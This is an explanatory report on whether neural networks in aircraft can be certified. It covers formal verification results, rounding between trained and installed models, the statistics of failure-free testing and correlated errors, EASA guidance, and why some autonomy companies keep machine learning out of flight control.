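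All these properties concern one piece of advice at one moment. But the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over a whole encounter, during which the advice changes the aircraft's path and the new path changes the next advice. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined this closed loop in 2022 under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions to safe starting positions and found encounters in which the prototype networks' advice led to a collision. A network could therefore satisfy many of the individual properties and still fail to keep the aircraft apart.

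Other researchers have since proved closed-loop properties by building the vehicle's motion into the network they verify. One problem set in the 2026 competition concerns a small controller for a simplified quadrotor drone. The tools had to check whether an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, falls as the drone moves, so that the drone settles towards its target. Two tools solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12, while no other tool solved more than nine. But the model of the drone's motion is itself a network trained to approximate the real physics, so the proofs apply to the approximation. Another set covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The tools must check, over the entire bounded state space, that a system starting in a region labelled safe will stay there. The tools proved six of the 12 problems in this set and refuted the other six.

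### What the tools could handle by 2026

The 2025 competition had 25 problem sets, including ACAS Xu and a large image classifier. The 2026 competition had 30, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. The table shows some of the 2026 sets, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
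|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Images in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 |
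| Images in 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

Collins Aerospace proposed the component-life networks as a realistic aviation example. The networks estimate how much longer a part such as a bearing or a pump will last. The properties require, for example, that the estimate stay within an expected range for given sensor readings, or that it move in the right direction as a reading changes. Seven tools solved every problem, proving 45 and refuting 17.

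The results for VGG16 show that Levy and Perl (2026) are too sweeping when they write, in *Bounding the Black Box*, that formal verification becomes intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Their view is sounder for the harder problem of finding what fraction of the inputs in a range produces a wrong output. To find this exactly, a solver must divide up the whole range instead of stopping at the first counterexample. Levy and Perl report that this took hours for ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons and more than 24 hours for slightly larger ones. They favour statistical estimates, which the next section covers.

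The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much a proof covers. An ACAS Xu property can apply to large ranges of distance, angle and speed. An image property usually covers one photograph and versions of it with slightly different pixel values, for which the network should give the same answer. In one set of problems, each of 3,072 values may change by a single brightness step out of 255. A proof then covers up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, far more than anyone could test, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. In another set, which concerns indoor robots, the camera may rotate by 0.00025 degrees or move by around a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than an aircraft on approach moves between any two frames. The best tools proved 93 of those 100 problems.

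Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The hardest image set uses classifiers trained this way, and the best tool solved only 38 of its 60 problems. One of these classifiers, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, is right on 57% of ordinary test images. For 35% of the test images, a solver can also prove that the answer stays correct when each value changes by up to eight brightness steps. For changes of up to two steps, the figures for a similar network are 84% and 66%. Ordinary networks, which have no such guarantee, classify well over 90% of the same images correctly.

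### The property has to be written down

A solver can check a property only if it is written as a formula. This is easy for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, because "the intruder is close and ahead" translates into a few inequalities. A runway camera's input is a grid of brightness values, and no known formula over those values separates pictures with a runway from pictures without one. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it instead of the network.

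A proof that a network gives stable answers near known photographs does not need such a formula, but it establishes a much weaker property. A person still has to label each known photograph. If the network is wrong about one of them, the proof shows only that it is also wrong about all the images near it. The proof also does not cover conditions missing from the collected photographs, such as a wet runway under a low sun.

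For the taxiway networks in the table, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two further numbers that represent variations in the scene. They joined this generator to the steering network and verified the two as a single network. Engineers can therefore write the property in terms of position and heading, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a taxiway with puddles. The applicant would need separate evidence that the generated images match what the real camera delivers.

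Even for systems with physical inputs, somebody has to think of the right properties to check. Requirements for conventional software have the same weakness, but a reviewer reading the code may notice behaviour that no requirement mentions, which will not happen by looking at a network's weights. Bak and Tran found the ACAS Xu collisions only because they checked whole encounters, which the original ten properties did not cover.

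The solver may also be wrong. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no such check for proofs, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. In a set of 200 problems on vision transformers, an image-processing design, ACT reported proofs for all of them, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody has found a counterexample to the other 77, but ACT was wrong on ten problems elsewhere in the competition. The runner-up overall, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

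An applicant could not rely on this kind of record, because DO-178C requires developers to show that any tool whose output replaces a verification step is fit for that use. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output proofs that a separate program can check. A small checker would be much easier to qualify than a large solver that runs on graphics processors.

### From the trained network to the installed code

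Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network performs thousands or millions of additions, and their order may differ between the developers' computer and the one on the aircraft. ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, so a small rounding difference can change the advice when two scores are nearly equal.

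This problem has arisen in the competition. Until 2025, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still receives its points, but its answer does not count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that how borderline cases are classified still depends on the software that runs the network.

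On an aircraft, the differences can be larger. Developers usually train a network with high-performance software that is unsuitable for avionics, then convert it, sometimes to 8-bit integers, which range only from −128 to 127. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA set out a method for showing that the installed model still behaves acceptably.

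Their method gives the conversion an error budget. Suppose a runway camera's position estimate must never be wrong by more than 5 metres on the test data, and the trained model's largest error is 4.6 metres. If the installed model's estimates never differ from the trained model's by more than 0.4 metres, its own error on those data cannot exceed 5. In symbols, with R as the permitted error, E as the trained model's largest error and ε as the largest difference between the two models, the requirement is

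E + ε ≤ R

Valot and colleagues derive similar budgets for average error and classifier accuracy. If the trained model already uses the whole budget, ε must be zero, so the installed model must reproduce the trained model exactly.

The more precisely the developers describe the model to the programmers who implement it, the smaller the difference can be. A purely mathematical description doesn't specify any rounding. A more detailed one specifies the number format and how to handle results too large for it. The next level also specifies the order of every addition and multiplication. The most detailed description assigns the operations to particular parts of the processor as well, some of which keep extra digits in intermediate results, with the goal of making outputs identical to the last bit. Each level takes more effort and ties the description more closely to particular hardware. Valot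 and colleagues tried the method on several industrial models and found that installed versions could keep the required properties even at reduced precision or on an embedded computer.

This approach can carry test results over to the aircraft, but a formal proof requires a limit on the difference between the two models that holds for every input in the range covered. Valot and colleagues measure that difference only on a finite set of samples. Suppose a solver has shown that the correct advisory beats every alternative by at least 0.01 throughout a range of inputs. If rounding never shifts any score by more than 0.004, two scores can move towards each other by at most 0.008, so the proof still holds on the aircraft.

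Some tools address part of this problem. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, allows for rounding when it computes its bounds on an ordinary processor, but the avionics computer may perform the operations in a different order. The specification language the competition introduced in 2026 allows a property to refer to two networks at once, so a solver could in principle prove that the trained network and its 8-bit version never differ by more than a stated amount, if the solver models the installed version's arithmetic correctly.

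## Can testing show that a learned component fails rarely enough?

Proving that a component is correct requires a formula for the correct answer, and nobody has one for recognising a runway in a picture. An applicant can instead run the component many times, count its mistakes and argue from the count that dangerous ones are rare. This works for moderate failure rates, but showing a rate as low as one failure in a billion flight hours takes more testing than anyone can do.

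### How long a test without failures has to be

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If T is long enough to make this probability 5%, a system with failure rate λ would pass the test only one time in twenty. Engineers who complete the test without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below λ. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 and solving for T gives

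T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | Less than a day |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A good system could also easily fail the test. One whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 5% chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. Its rate would need to be about 58 times lower for that chance to reach 95%.

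The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test represents real use, and that the system does not change. Learned components can violate all three assumptions. A camera's error rate varies with the weather and the season, so a test flown mostly in summer may measure the wrong average. The test flights must also encounter rare conditions about as often as airline flights will. If the developers retrain the network, the hours flown with the old version no longer count directly as evidence for the new one.

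The classic case against relying on such tests is Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The two NASA engineers considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies.

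Developers normally correct a program when it fails, so its reliability improves during testing. Some engineers hoped to extrapolate this improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The extrapolation would be even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining to correct one mistake can introduce others.

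### What prior knowledge, fleets and simulators can add

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the test results. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this approach in 1993 and concluded that it does not remove the problem. If the engineers start with no preference among possible failure rates, the probability that a system will survive another t hours after T hours without a failure is

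T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore one half. To bring the probability of failure in the next hour down to 10⁻⁹, the engineers still need about a billion failure-free hours.

The test can be shorter if the engineers start with more confidence in the program. Suppose they are 99% sure that it contains no dangerous error, and allow a 1% chance that it contains one that causes a failure every million hours on average. The overall probability of failure in the next hour is then 10⁻⁸. Testing for 100,000 hours without a failure barely changes this, because a program with that error would probably pass too. After 2.3 million hours without a failure, the probability falls to 10⁻⁹. This test takes about a thousandth of the time in the table, but the engineers need evidence from outside the test to justify the 99%. For conventional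 software, the quality of the development process might provide it. Such confidence is much harder to justify for a runway camera whose developers already know that it gets some images wrong. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, still describes the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as relatively modest.

Fleet experience provides many more hours than a test programme. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes would accumulate 60 million hours over its working life. If no failure occurred, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁸, or fifty times the limit for a catastrophic condition. An operator could collect some of these hours more safely by running the component without letting it influence the aircraft, then comparing its output with the true position. At three million hours a year, this could support a claim of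 10⁻⁷ after ten years, provided that nobody updated the network during that period.

A simulator can run faster than real time, and on many computers at once. Butler and Finelli show that the benefit depends on how often the system receives an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours takes 1.1 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, 32 years for one with an input every hour, and 16 days for one with an input every month. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second. A landing camera is closer to the systems with infrequent inputs if a whole approach counts as one input. If 1,000 computers each simulated ten approaches a minute, they would complete three billion approaches in about seven months.

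Those approaches would measure how often the camera system fails in the simulator. Suppose that once in a million real landings, standing water reflects the runway lights in a way the simulator does not reproduce, and the camera system always fails when this happens. Its real failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per landing, but the simulated approaches would include none of these failures. Three billion simulated approaches are useful for finding mistakes and comparing versions of a network. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the applicant would also need evidence that the simulator leaves out nothing important that happens more than about once in a billion landings.

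### Why separate versions do not multiply

Another possible shortcut is to test several versions separately and multiply their failure probabilities. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

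Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate with one another. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs meant to resemble real use.

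The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. If programs with that average had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. The researchers found 1,255 such inputs and rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other experiments have since confirmed the result, according to Butler and Finelli.

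Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others and programs tend to fail on the hard ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program independently fails on 1% of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then has an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the rates of two programs gives 10⁻⁸, but they fail together on 1% of 1% of the hard inputs, which is 10⁻⁶ of all inputs.

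Experiments cannot establish that very reliable programs fail independently, although they can disprove independence in programs that fail fairly often. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test will probably show no joint failures, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

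Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Les Hatton's finding that using several versions may give useful gains even when their failures aren't independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among three programs written by AI coding agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining programs written by different models gave less than half the gain that independence would predict. An applicant would therefore have to measure the gain instead of calculating it from each program's failure rate.

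Neural networks that perform the same task also share mistakes. If two networks each have an error rate of p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the probability that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the networks always err together. For two networks that are each wrong once in 10,000 images, a correlation of only 0.001 makes shared mistakes about 11 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the second network is right on only half of the images that the first gets wrong.

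A correlation of 0.5 between two networks' errors is realistic. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with a penalty for failing on the same images. The best results came at a correlation of around 0.5, where the pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. Pushing networks to disagree more eventually makes them worse at the task. The errors were least correlated on the images where the networks were most uncertain, so the networks were more likely to share confident mistakes, which a check for uncertainty would tend to miss.

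Buying the networks from different suppliers may not solve the problem, because their training data may overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Most of this evidence comes from language models and program code, so it may not carry over to runway cameras. The correlations measured in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise apply only to the datasets and models in that study. Networks using cameras that work at different wavelengths might share fewer mistakes than networks that process the same image, but an applicant would have to test this.

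### From an error per image to a failure per flight hour

Developers usually report a network's errors per image, whereas the safety limits apply per flight hour. If a network processes K images an hour and each is wrong with a small probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one wrong image in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ pKt

At ten images a second, K is 36,000. If a mistake on any one image could cause a catastrophe, p could not exceed 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Designers avoid this impossible requirement by combining several images, so that a single mistake does no harm.

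Take a landing camera that produces ten position estimates a second during the last 30 seconds of an approach, for a total of 300. The system divides these into 60 groups of five and uses the median of each group, so at least three of the five estimates must be badly wrong, and in the same direction, to mislead it. To be cautious, assume that all bad estimates are wrong in the same direction. If one image in 10,000 gives a bad estimate, and the errors are independent, the probability of a misleading group is about

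10 × (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹¹

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three images out of five. Over 60 groups, the probability is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per approach. Under the FAA's one-hour rule for failures in a single phase of flight, that is also 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. This meets the limit for a catastrophic condition, even though the network is wrong once in 10,000 images. A test of 30,000 independent images without an error would be enough to support that error rate.

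The errors will not be independent. Images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so whatever causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next. In the table, the error rate stays at one image in 10,000 and only the clustering of the errors changes.

| How the errors occur | Probability of a misleading position per approach |
|---|---|
| Independently from one image to the next | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
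| In whole groups of five images | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Throughout whole approaches | 10⁻⁴ |

The result is ten million times worse in the second case than in the first. The third case is less bad only because the same number of wrong images is concentrated in fewer approaches. Even a little clustering exceeds the limit. If 99% of the wrong images were isolated and only 1% came from approaches on which the network was wrong throughout, one approach in a million would still be of this kind.

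The applicant therefore has to count approaches as well as images. The test of 30,000 images covers only 100 approaches, at 300 images each. If the component fails on none of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 3% per approach. Showing that it meets the limit for a major condition, 10⁻⁵, would take 300,000 approaches without a failure, which 100 aircraft each making five landings a day would complete in about 20 months. Showing that it meets the limit for a hazardous condition would take the same aircraft 164 years. Even these approaches might not be fully independent, since many would use the same runways in similar weather.

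### What generalisation bounds can promise

A network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data from the same conditions. This difference is called the generalisation gap. Statistical learning theory gives upper limits on the gap, called generalisation bounds. These hold with a stated confidence if the data are independent samples of the conditions the network will meet.

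The simplest bound counts the networks that training could have produced. If there are N of them, and the developers have n samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is no larger than

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

The bound grows with N because a training process with more networks to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the training data by luck. A network with 3.6 million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power of 115 million forms. With a million training images, the bound on the gap is about 630 percentage points, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 400 billion images. Even for a network with 13,000 parameters, the size of one from ACAS Xu, a million samples give a bound of 38 percentage points.

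The networks can perform better than these numbers because the bound has to cover every network that training could have produced, including ones that merely memorised the training images. Researchers have derived much tighter bounds by considering what a particular network has learned.

Developers can avoid the problem of network size by testing the finished network on data that played no part in its training. Only one network is then under test, so N is 1 and the number of parameters no longer matters. The formula still requires far more data than necessary when errors are rare. To estimate an error rate to within 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the rule for a failure-free test requires only three billion. No method that relies on the samples alone can require much less data than that, because a network with an error rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of making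 no mistakes on n samples.

### From a test score to a safety assessment

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, outlines how an applicant could turn these measurements into a failure probability. The applicant first describes the learned component's inputs and outputs, lists the ways it can fail, and chooses performance metrics that reflect those failures. For a runway camera, the fraction of approaches with a position error large enough to put the aircraft off the runway would be a better metric than the average error, because the danger comes from those few large errors.

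Under anticipated means of compliance SA-01-7, the metrics should provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure. SA-01-8 then adds a margin for the generalisation gap:

error in operation ≤ error on the development data + generalisation gap

If a component fails on 0.2% of the development data and the gap is at most 0.1 percentage points, the applicant would use 0.3%. The applicant then works out how the surrounding software changes this figure, for example when it takes the median of several images. The applicant also looks for regions of the operational design domain where errors are unusually high, and either restricts operation there or changes the design. The applicant derives the safety requirements from all these steps. If the margin is too large to be useful, EASA suggests constraining the learning process to obtain a tighter bound, or changing the system's architecture.

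The method gives applicants a sensible order of work, but it does not reduce the amount of data they need. EASA cautions that the errors in SA-01-8 are averages. In a footnote, it acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analyses is "challenging" and needs further investigation. It expected results from MLEAP, a European research project on the approval of machine learning, to help refine the method. If an applicant duplicates a function to improve reliability, EASA also wants a check that reliability does improve, for instance by confirming that the errors are uncorrelated.

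Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from a safety limit and derives the accuracy a network needs. His example is a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment divides this limit among the possible causes and allows the learned component to miss a sign on no more than two taxi operations in 10,000.

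The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If misses are independent, the probability of that is

P = Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where p is the probability of a miss in one image. A value of 0.124 just meets the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. Thus a network that misses one image in ten can be part of a component that misses only one sign in 20,000. He then applies the bound for a single network with a tolerance of 0.012 and a δ of 0.001, and obtains a minimum of 26,393 independent test samples.

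Pai recognises that successive images are not independent, but argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements because the applicant must verify the finished component on realistic image sequences. Without that verification, a component could satisfy the requirement for single images and still break the limit for the whole taxi operation. If it always succeeded on all 12 images of a sign or failed on all 12, it would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. To check the limit directly at 95% confidence, the applicant would need about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign, all successful. That is feasible for a taxi warning, but a limit of 10⁻⁹ per encounter would require three billion encounters.

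The tools that Levy and Perl recommend, RoMA and gRoMA, are meant to estimate how often rare failures occur without having to observe them. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the tail to estimate how often this confidence would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of inputs and averages the results. On small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes.

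The estimate is weakest in the tail of the distribution. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 1,000 normally distributed samples is typically little more than three away. The samples can therefore fit a normal distribution well without being evidence of its shape that far out. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution, even after the transformation. gRoMA also starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly, so its estimate covers small disturbances to familiar cases and excludes, for example, a runway scene that the network misclassifies from the outset.

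## Why do some designers keep learned components out of flight control?

Several companies that build pilotless aircraft avoid these problems by keeping machine learning off the aircraft, or at least out of its controls. The most outspoken is Reliable Robotics, a Californian company automating the Cessna 208 Caravan, an 8,000-pound turboprop that carries freight to small American towns. Its system will taxi, take off, fly and land, at first with a pilot aboard and later with one on the ground. In or after May 2023, the company's chief executive, Robert Rose, told NBAA, the American business-aviation association, "We don't use AI on the airplane."

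Robert Rose described the task as moving from a prototype that may fail on one mission in 100 to a system that fails once in 100 million hours. For one-hour missions, that is a millionfold improvement. The target matches the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for catastrophic failure conditions on small aeroplanes above 6,000 pounds. Rose doesn't think flight hours can show that a system meets it. In The Vertical Space's *#56 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*, a December 2023 podcast interview, he suggested that a record of several thousand hours might support a failure rate of one in a hundred.

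### Control, perception or both

The label "AI" doesn't reliably show what a company has left out. At a conference session reported by NBAA (2024), Mark Groden, chief executive of the flight-control company Skyryse, counted ordinary if-then rules as "deterministic AI". He saw uses for non-deterministic AI mainly off the aircraft, such as in maintenance and scheduling. It is more useful to ask whether developers fitted any part of the software to data, and whether that part commands the aircraft or interprets its surroundings.

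Reliable Robotics keeps learned components out of both flight control and the processing of sensor data. In 2023, the company's Robert Rose described its onboard software as procedural logic and if statements. In The Vertical Space's *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*, recorded soon after he testified to Congress in December 2025, he also ruled out neural networks that process camera images or data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. During its first six months, the company had listed possible technical solutions to each problem, including cameras, and then crossed off those it saw no way to certify.

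Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an air taxi with no pilot aboard. The sixth-generation aircraft first flew on 16 December 2025, according to ASDNews' *Wisk Announces Strategic Support for US Government's eVTOL* (2025). Wisk's undated page *Autonomy, explained* states that autonomy "isn't artificial intelligence or machine learning" and describes logic-driven, procedural decision-making software with deterministic outcomes. The aircraft also has several independent perception systems that watch the surrounding airspace, according to Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works*. Neither page specifies whether any of these systems is learned, so Wisk may exclude machine learning only from decisions and control.

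Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and shopping by drone, has a looser policy. Jon Hanlon, its director of maintenance and airworthiness, told NBAA that "a static set of code, leveraging machine learning" could operate an aircraft at least as safely as a human. In sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023), the company's engineers describe deep-learning models that run on the drone and detect other aircraft by sound. In March 2026, the company was still advertising for an onboard-perception engineer in Zipline's *Senior or Staff MLE* (2026). In a similar undated advertisement, Zipline's *Autonomy Droid Perception SWE*, it tells applicants to expect to release a new feature, or sometimes a new model, about every six weeks. "Static" therefore probably means that the software, including any networks, stays frozen between releases.

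These are all companies' descriptions of their own products. Reliable Robotics and Wisk have a commercial interest in presenting their software as familiar to regulators, and suppliers of learned perception have a commercial interest in presenting theirs as necessary.

### What conventional code offers

The clearest advantage of conventional code is that regulators already have an accepted way to approve it. Rose estimated in 2023 that 90 to 95% of what his company, Reliable Robotics, had agreed with the FAA matched guidance the agency had already published. For the rest, the company proposed its own standards or adapted existing ones. For example, the FAA had no rule for how closely an automated aircraft must follow the yellow line on a taxiway, so the company derived one from the standards for automatic landing.

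An applicant can therefore fill a gap in the standards, but some gaps are harder to fill than others. Everyone agrees on how to measure the distance between a wheel and a yellow line, but for a network that interprets images, the applicant and the regulator would first have to agree on how to show that the training data were adequate. Rose complains that no regulator has a precedent for this and that even academics have no consensus.

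Automatic landing is an example of the accepted process. Engineers build a detailed simulation of the aircraft and run it through the whole range of conditions they want approved, such as every crosswind up to 15 knots, combined with different air densities, weights, balances and equipment failures. They then look for places to fly some of the worst combinations in a real aircraft, to check the simulation's accuracy. Simulating the whole range is practical because a few numbers describe each landing. If five quantities take 20 values each, there are 3.2 million combinations, which a computer can simulate.

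In principle, engineers could run a learned pitch controller through the same simulations as the conventional formula, because both take the same few inputs. This wouldn't work for a learned system that interprets runway camera images, since no short list of numbers describes everything that might appear in them. The lack of an accepted process is therefore a more serious obstacle to learned perception than to learned control.

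Rose also objects that nobody can prove by analysis that a software algorithm is, say, 99.999% accurate. The same is true of conventional code, for which regulators accept development assurance in place of such a proof.

Another reason is that the behaviour of conventional software is easier to trace after something goes wrong. Investigators can follow a bad elevator command back to a line of code and the requirement behind it. With a frozen network, they can reproduce the bad command by feeding in the recorded inputs, but they cannot tell from the weights why the network produced it. Recording those inputs may also require a lot of storage. A pitch controller that takes in three 32-bit numbers 50 times a second reads about 2 megabytes an hour, while a one-megapixel black-and-white camera taking ten pictures a second produces 36 gigabytes.

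The argument from cost and delay is harder to assess. The Air Current reports that in August 2022 the FAA accepted the certification basis for Reliable Robotics' autopilot, the list of rules it must meet. In *Statement of Robert W. Rose* (2025), Rose said that by December 2025 the agency had also agreed to the detailed plans and means of compliance. In the interview that followed, he said that the company still had hundreds of pieces of evidence to submit. He had told the 2024 conference that he expected certificated, remotely piloted Caravans in 2027, ten years after the company's founding. Conventional code therefore doesn't guarantee quick approval, even in a design that follows precedent wherever possible.

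A learned component could take even longer, but no one knows how much longer, and that uncertainty is a problem for a company that depends on investors. Retraining would add to the work. Zipline can release software every few weeks partly because its drones are small. According to Rose, the FAA has approved small drones for particular heights, speeds and places, but has not accepted that approach for large autonomous aircraft.

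Finally, conventional control already works. Airliners have landed automatically since the 1960s, and a neural network could improve little on the two-constant pitch formula for an ordinary aeroplane. Wisk claims more broadly that its aircraft uses the technology responsible for more than 93% of automated pilot functions on today's commercial flights. That figure counts only functions that are already automated, so it leaves out tasks that pilots still do by eye, such as looking for other aircraft.

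Rose's interviewers also asked how hand-written rules could handle unforeseen situations. He answered that his engineers list everything they can imagine going wrong and write code for each case, unless they can show that it is extremely improbable. That leaves out whatever they fail to imagine, but a learned component offers no guarantee in those situations either, since they may lie outside its training data and its ODD. Wisk's aircraft will initially fly fixed routes to fixed destinations, according to Painter (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tyler Painter*. This also reduces the number of possible surprises.

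### The argument from determinism

Many people in the industry object to neural networks because they consider them non-deterministic. *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, July 2026) gives a common version of this argument, that some AI models "can produce different outputs from similar inputs".

A system is deterministic if identical inputs always produce identical outputs, and a neural network with frozen weights is deterministic on suitable hardware. Conventional programs also give different outputs for similar inputs, often on purpose. For example, a low-altitude warning set to 500 feet sounds at 499 feet but not at 501.

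The difference is that engineers know where the warning changes, because somebody wrote the number 500. They also know how sensitive the pitch formula is. If K₁ is 1.5, an error of 0.1 degrees in the measured pitch moves the elevator by 0.15 degrees, whatever the aircraft is doing. For a network made of ReLU layers, the simplest guarantee multiplies together the most that each layer can magnify a change:

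change in output ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ × change in input

If each of five layers can magnify a change by up to four times, the whole network could magnify it by up to 1,024 times. Under that limit, the same 0.1-degree error could move the elevator command by up to 102 degrees, far more than any elevator can travel. The real worst case is probably much smaller, but finding it requires formal verification or a tighter calculation. Engineers who repeat a test on a deterministic network get the same answer, but determinism alone doesn't let them predict how the network will respond to an input they haven't tried.

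The argument from determinism is much stronger against components that keep learning in service. If 1,000 aircraft each kept learning from their own flights, the fleet would soon contain 1,000 different programs. Two of them might respond differently to identical sensor readings, so a test on one aircraft would be weak evidence about the rest. After an accident, investigators would need to recover the weights as they were when it happened.

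A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small processing units. If the units add their results in whatever order they finish, rounding can make the total vary slightly from run to run. Engineers can usually prevent this by fixing the order, though the computation then runs somewhat slower. However, a simple neural network performs the same number of operations for every input, which can make its running time easier to predict than that of a program with many branches.

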